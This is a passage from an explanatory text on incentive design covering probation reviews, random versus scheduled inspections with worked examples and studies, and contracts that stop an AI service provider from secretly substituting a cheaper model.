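This suggests that short probation periods serve some other purpose, such as finding out whether a new employee is any good. The employer can also gain by keeping the review date secret. In another example, secretly choosing at random between an early and a late review raises the employer's payoff by 5.5%. The early review alone would not motivate the agent, but the late one provides more incentive than necessary, and the agent must choose effort without knowing which review will happen. The gain may be much smaller if the agent can change effort after the early date has passed.

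### Scheduled or surprise inspections

Some work has no natural end, so the principal has to inspect it repeatedly. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, consider a regulator who inspects a firm's quality and publishes the result. The firm receives no bonus but profits from a good reputation. Its quality changes over time, partly by chance and partly through effort.

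If the regulator inspects at fixed intervals, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next is furthest away. The interval must be short enough to motivate the firm even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary the rest of the time. Random inspections that are equally likely every day avoid this excess.

For example, suppose effort is rewarded only at the next inspection, and the reward's value to the firm shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a month until then, because the firm is impatient and quality may change. If effort is worthwhile only when the firm keeps at least half of that value, scheduled inspections must come at least every 6.9 months, while random ones can come every 10 months on average.

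Scheduled inspections can be spaced out, which helps when a regulator wants to know a firm's quality, for instance to warn customers or prevent an accident. A second inspection within a month adds little information. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are best when information is the main concern. When motivating effort matters too, each inspection should be followed by a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections, after which the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

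Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found evidence of the incentive problem in US nursing homes. Inspectors usually arrive unannounced, but often on a predictable schedule. The homes made less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and patients' survival followed the same pattern. Using a model fitted to these data, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi estimate that unpredictable timing could raise effort as much as 12% more inspections would, with very little loss of information.

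Predictable inspections can give better incentives than surprise ones. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle study a project that ends in either success (a breakthrough) or failure (a breakdown). The principal inspects the agent's past effort and fires an agent who has shirked. They find that inspections should be predictable if work mainly brings about a breakthrough, and random if it mainly prevents a breakdown.

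For example, if a shirking agent's project has a 10% chance of breaking down each month, it has a 28% chance of lasting until an inspection at exactly 12 months, but a 49% chance of lasting until one that is equally likely to come after 1 month or after 23. The random inspection is therefore more likely to catch the agent.

Now suppose that a project can end only in a breakthrough, which has a 10% chance of happening each month if the agent works. A shirking agent's project is sure to be still running at either inspection. The 28% and 49% are now the chances that the principal has to pay for inspecting an agent who works, so the fixed date is cheaper. (This ignores discounting.)

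In this model, an agent who has already shirked may expect the next inspection to reveal it, and so has less reason to start working again. In Varas and colleagues' model, an inspection shows only current quality, so the firm can recover. Ball and Knoepfle find that random and scheduled inspections do equally well if there are no breakthroughs or breakdowns and inspections always detect past shirking. If inspections can miss shirking, repeating one soon afterwards is wasteful, so the principal may want a period without inspections after each one, even where surprise is valuable.

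In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) considers a principal who pays a fixed wage, motivates the agent with the threat of dismissal, and also chooses what the test detects. If the agent must work throughout, the best test produces rare bad news at random times, and the principal fires the agent the first time bad news arrives. The principal doesn't keep a running tally of small faults, because an agent who could follow the tally would adjust effort to it.

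Bad news becomes rarer but more reliable the longer the agent has been in the job. A long-serving agent has more to lose from dismissal, so less frequent tests are enough. If the principal is willing to let the agent eventually stop exerting effort, the best arrangement includes a trial period, and the agent may earn permanent tenure. Wong notes that workers become less likely to lose their jobs the longer they have held them, though other theories, such as gradual learning about whether a worker suits the job, also predict this.

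### Contracts the client can end at any time

In all these models the principal sets the timing in advance. However, a client who subscribes to an AI service can often leave at any time, and may do so because of the results. Leaving in response to results can ruin a contract that pays only for a perfect record, and sometimes one that pays for each success (see the section on errors in the check).

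Velasevic and colleagues show that the problem arises even when the service lasts at most two tasks. Suppose the promised model costs the provider 8 per task and succeeds 75% of the time, while a cheap model costs nothing and succeeds 25% of the time. The client pays only if every task succeeds, and then pays 16 if it leaves after one task and 32 if it leaves after two. These sums are just enough to make the provider use the promised model if the number of tasks is fixed in advance.

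But if the client leaves as soon as a task succeeds, a provider with the promised model usually stops after one task and collects 16. If that task fails, the provider has to pay for a second one and can no longer earn anything. The cheap model then becomes more profitable.

The remedy described earlier, a fixed sum for any record that fits the promised model at least as well as the cheap one, here means paying 32 if there are at least as many successes as failures. The table gives the provider's average profit from the promised model, followed by its profit from the cheap one:

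| When the client leaves | Pay for a perfect record | Fixed sum of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| After one task | 4 or 4 | 16 or 8 |
| After two tasks | 2 or 2 | 14 or 14 |
| At the first success, or after two tasks | 2 or 4 | 20 or 14 |
| At the first failure, or after two tasks | 4 or 2 | 10 or 8 |

Under the fixed sum, the provider never does better with the cheap model. To find that sum, the client takes each possible rule for leaving and divides the extra cost of using the promised model until the client leaves by the amount that model adds to the chance of payment. The client must offer the largest of these results. In the example, 20 would be enough if everyone knew that the client would leave at the first success. The other 12 is needed because the client might stay for both tasks.

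This calculation requires knowing how often each model succeeds. A client who knows only the promised success rate can keep a score instead. If the provider promises 75%, the client can start the score at 1 and multiply it by 0.75 after each success and by 1.75 after each failure. If the provider keeps its promise, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the success rate is only 50%, the score tends to grow. The client can therefore refuse payment when the score is above 20. The size of the fixed sum still depends on the cheap model's cost and success rate.

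A contract designed to deter a provider from using one cheap model may not deter it from using others, sometimes even one that is both less accurate and more expensive. In data on Anthropic's Claude models, however, a contract designed against one of them deterred the provider from using any of the others. Velasevic and colleagues also assume the worst possible rule for when users leave. A client with a good idea of how its users behave could probably offer less.
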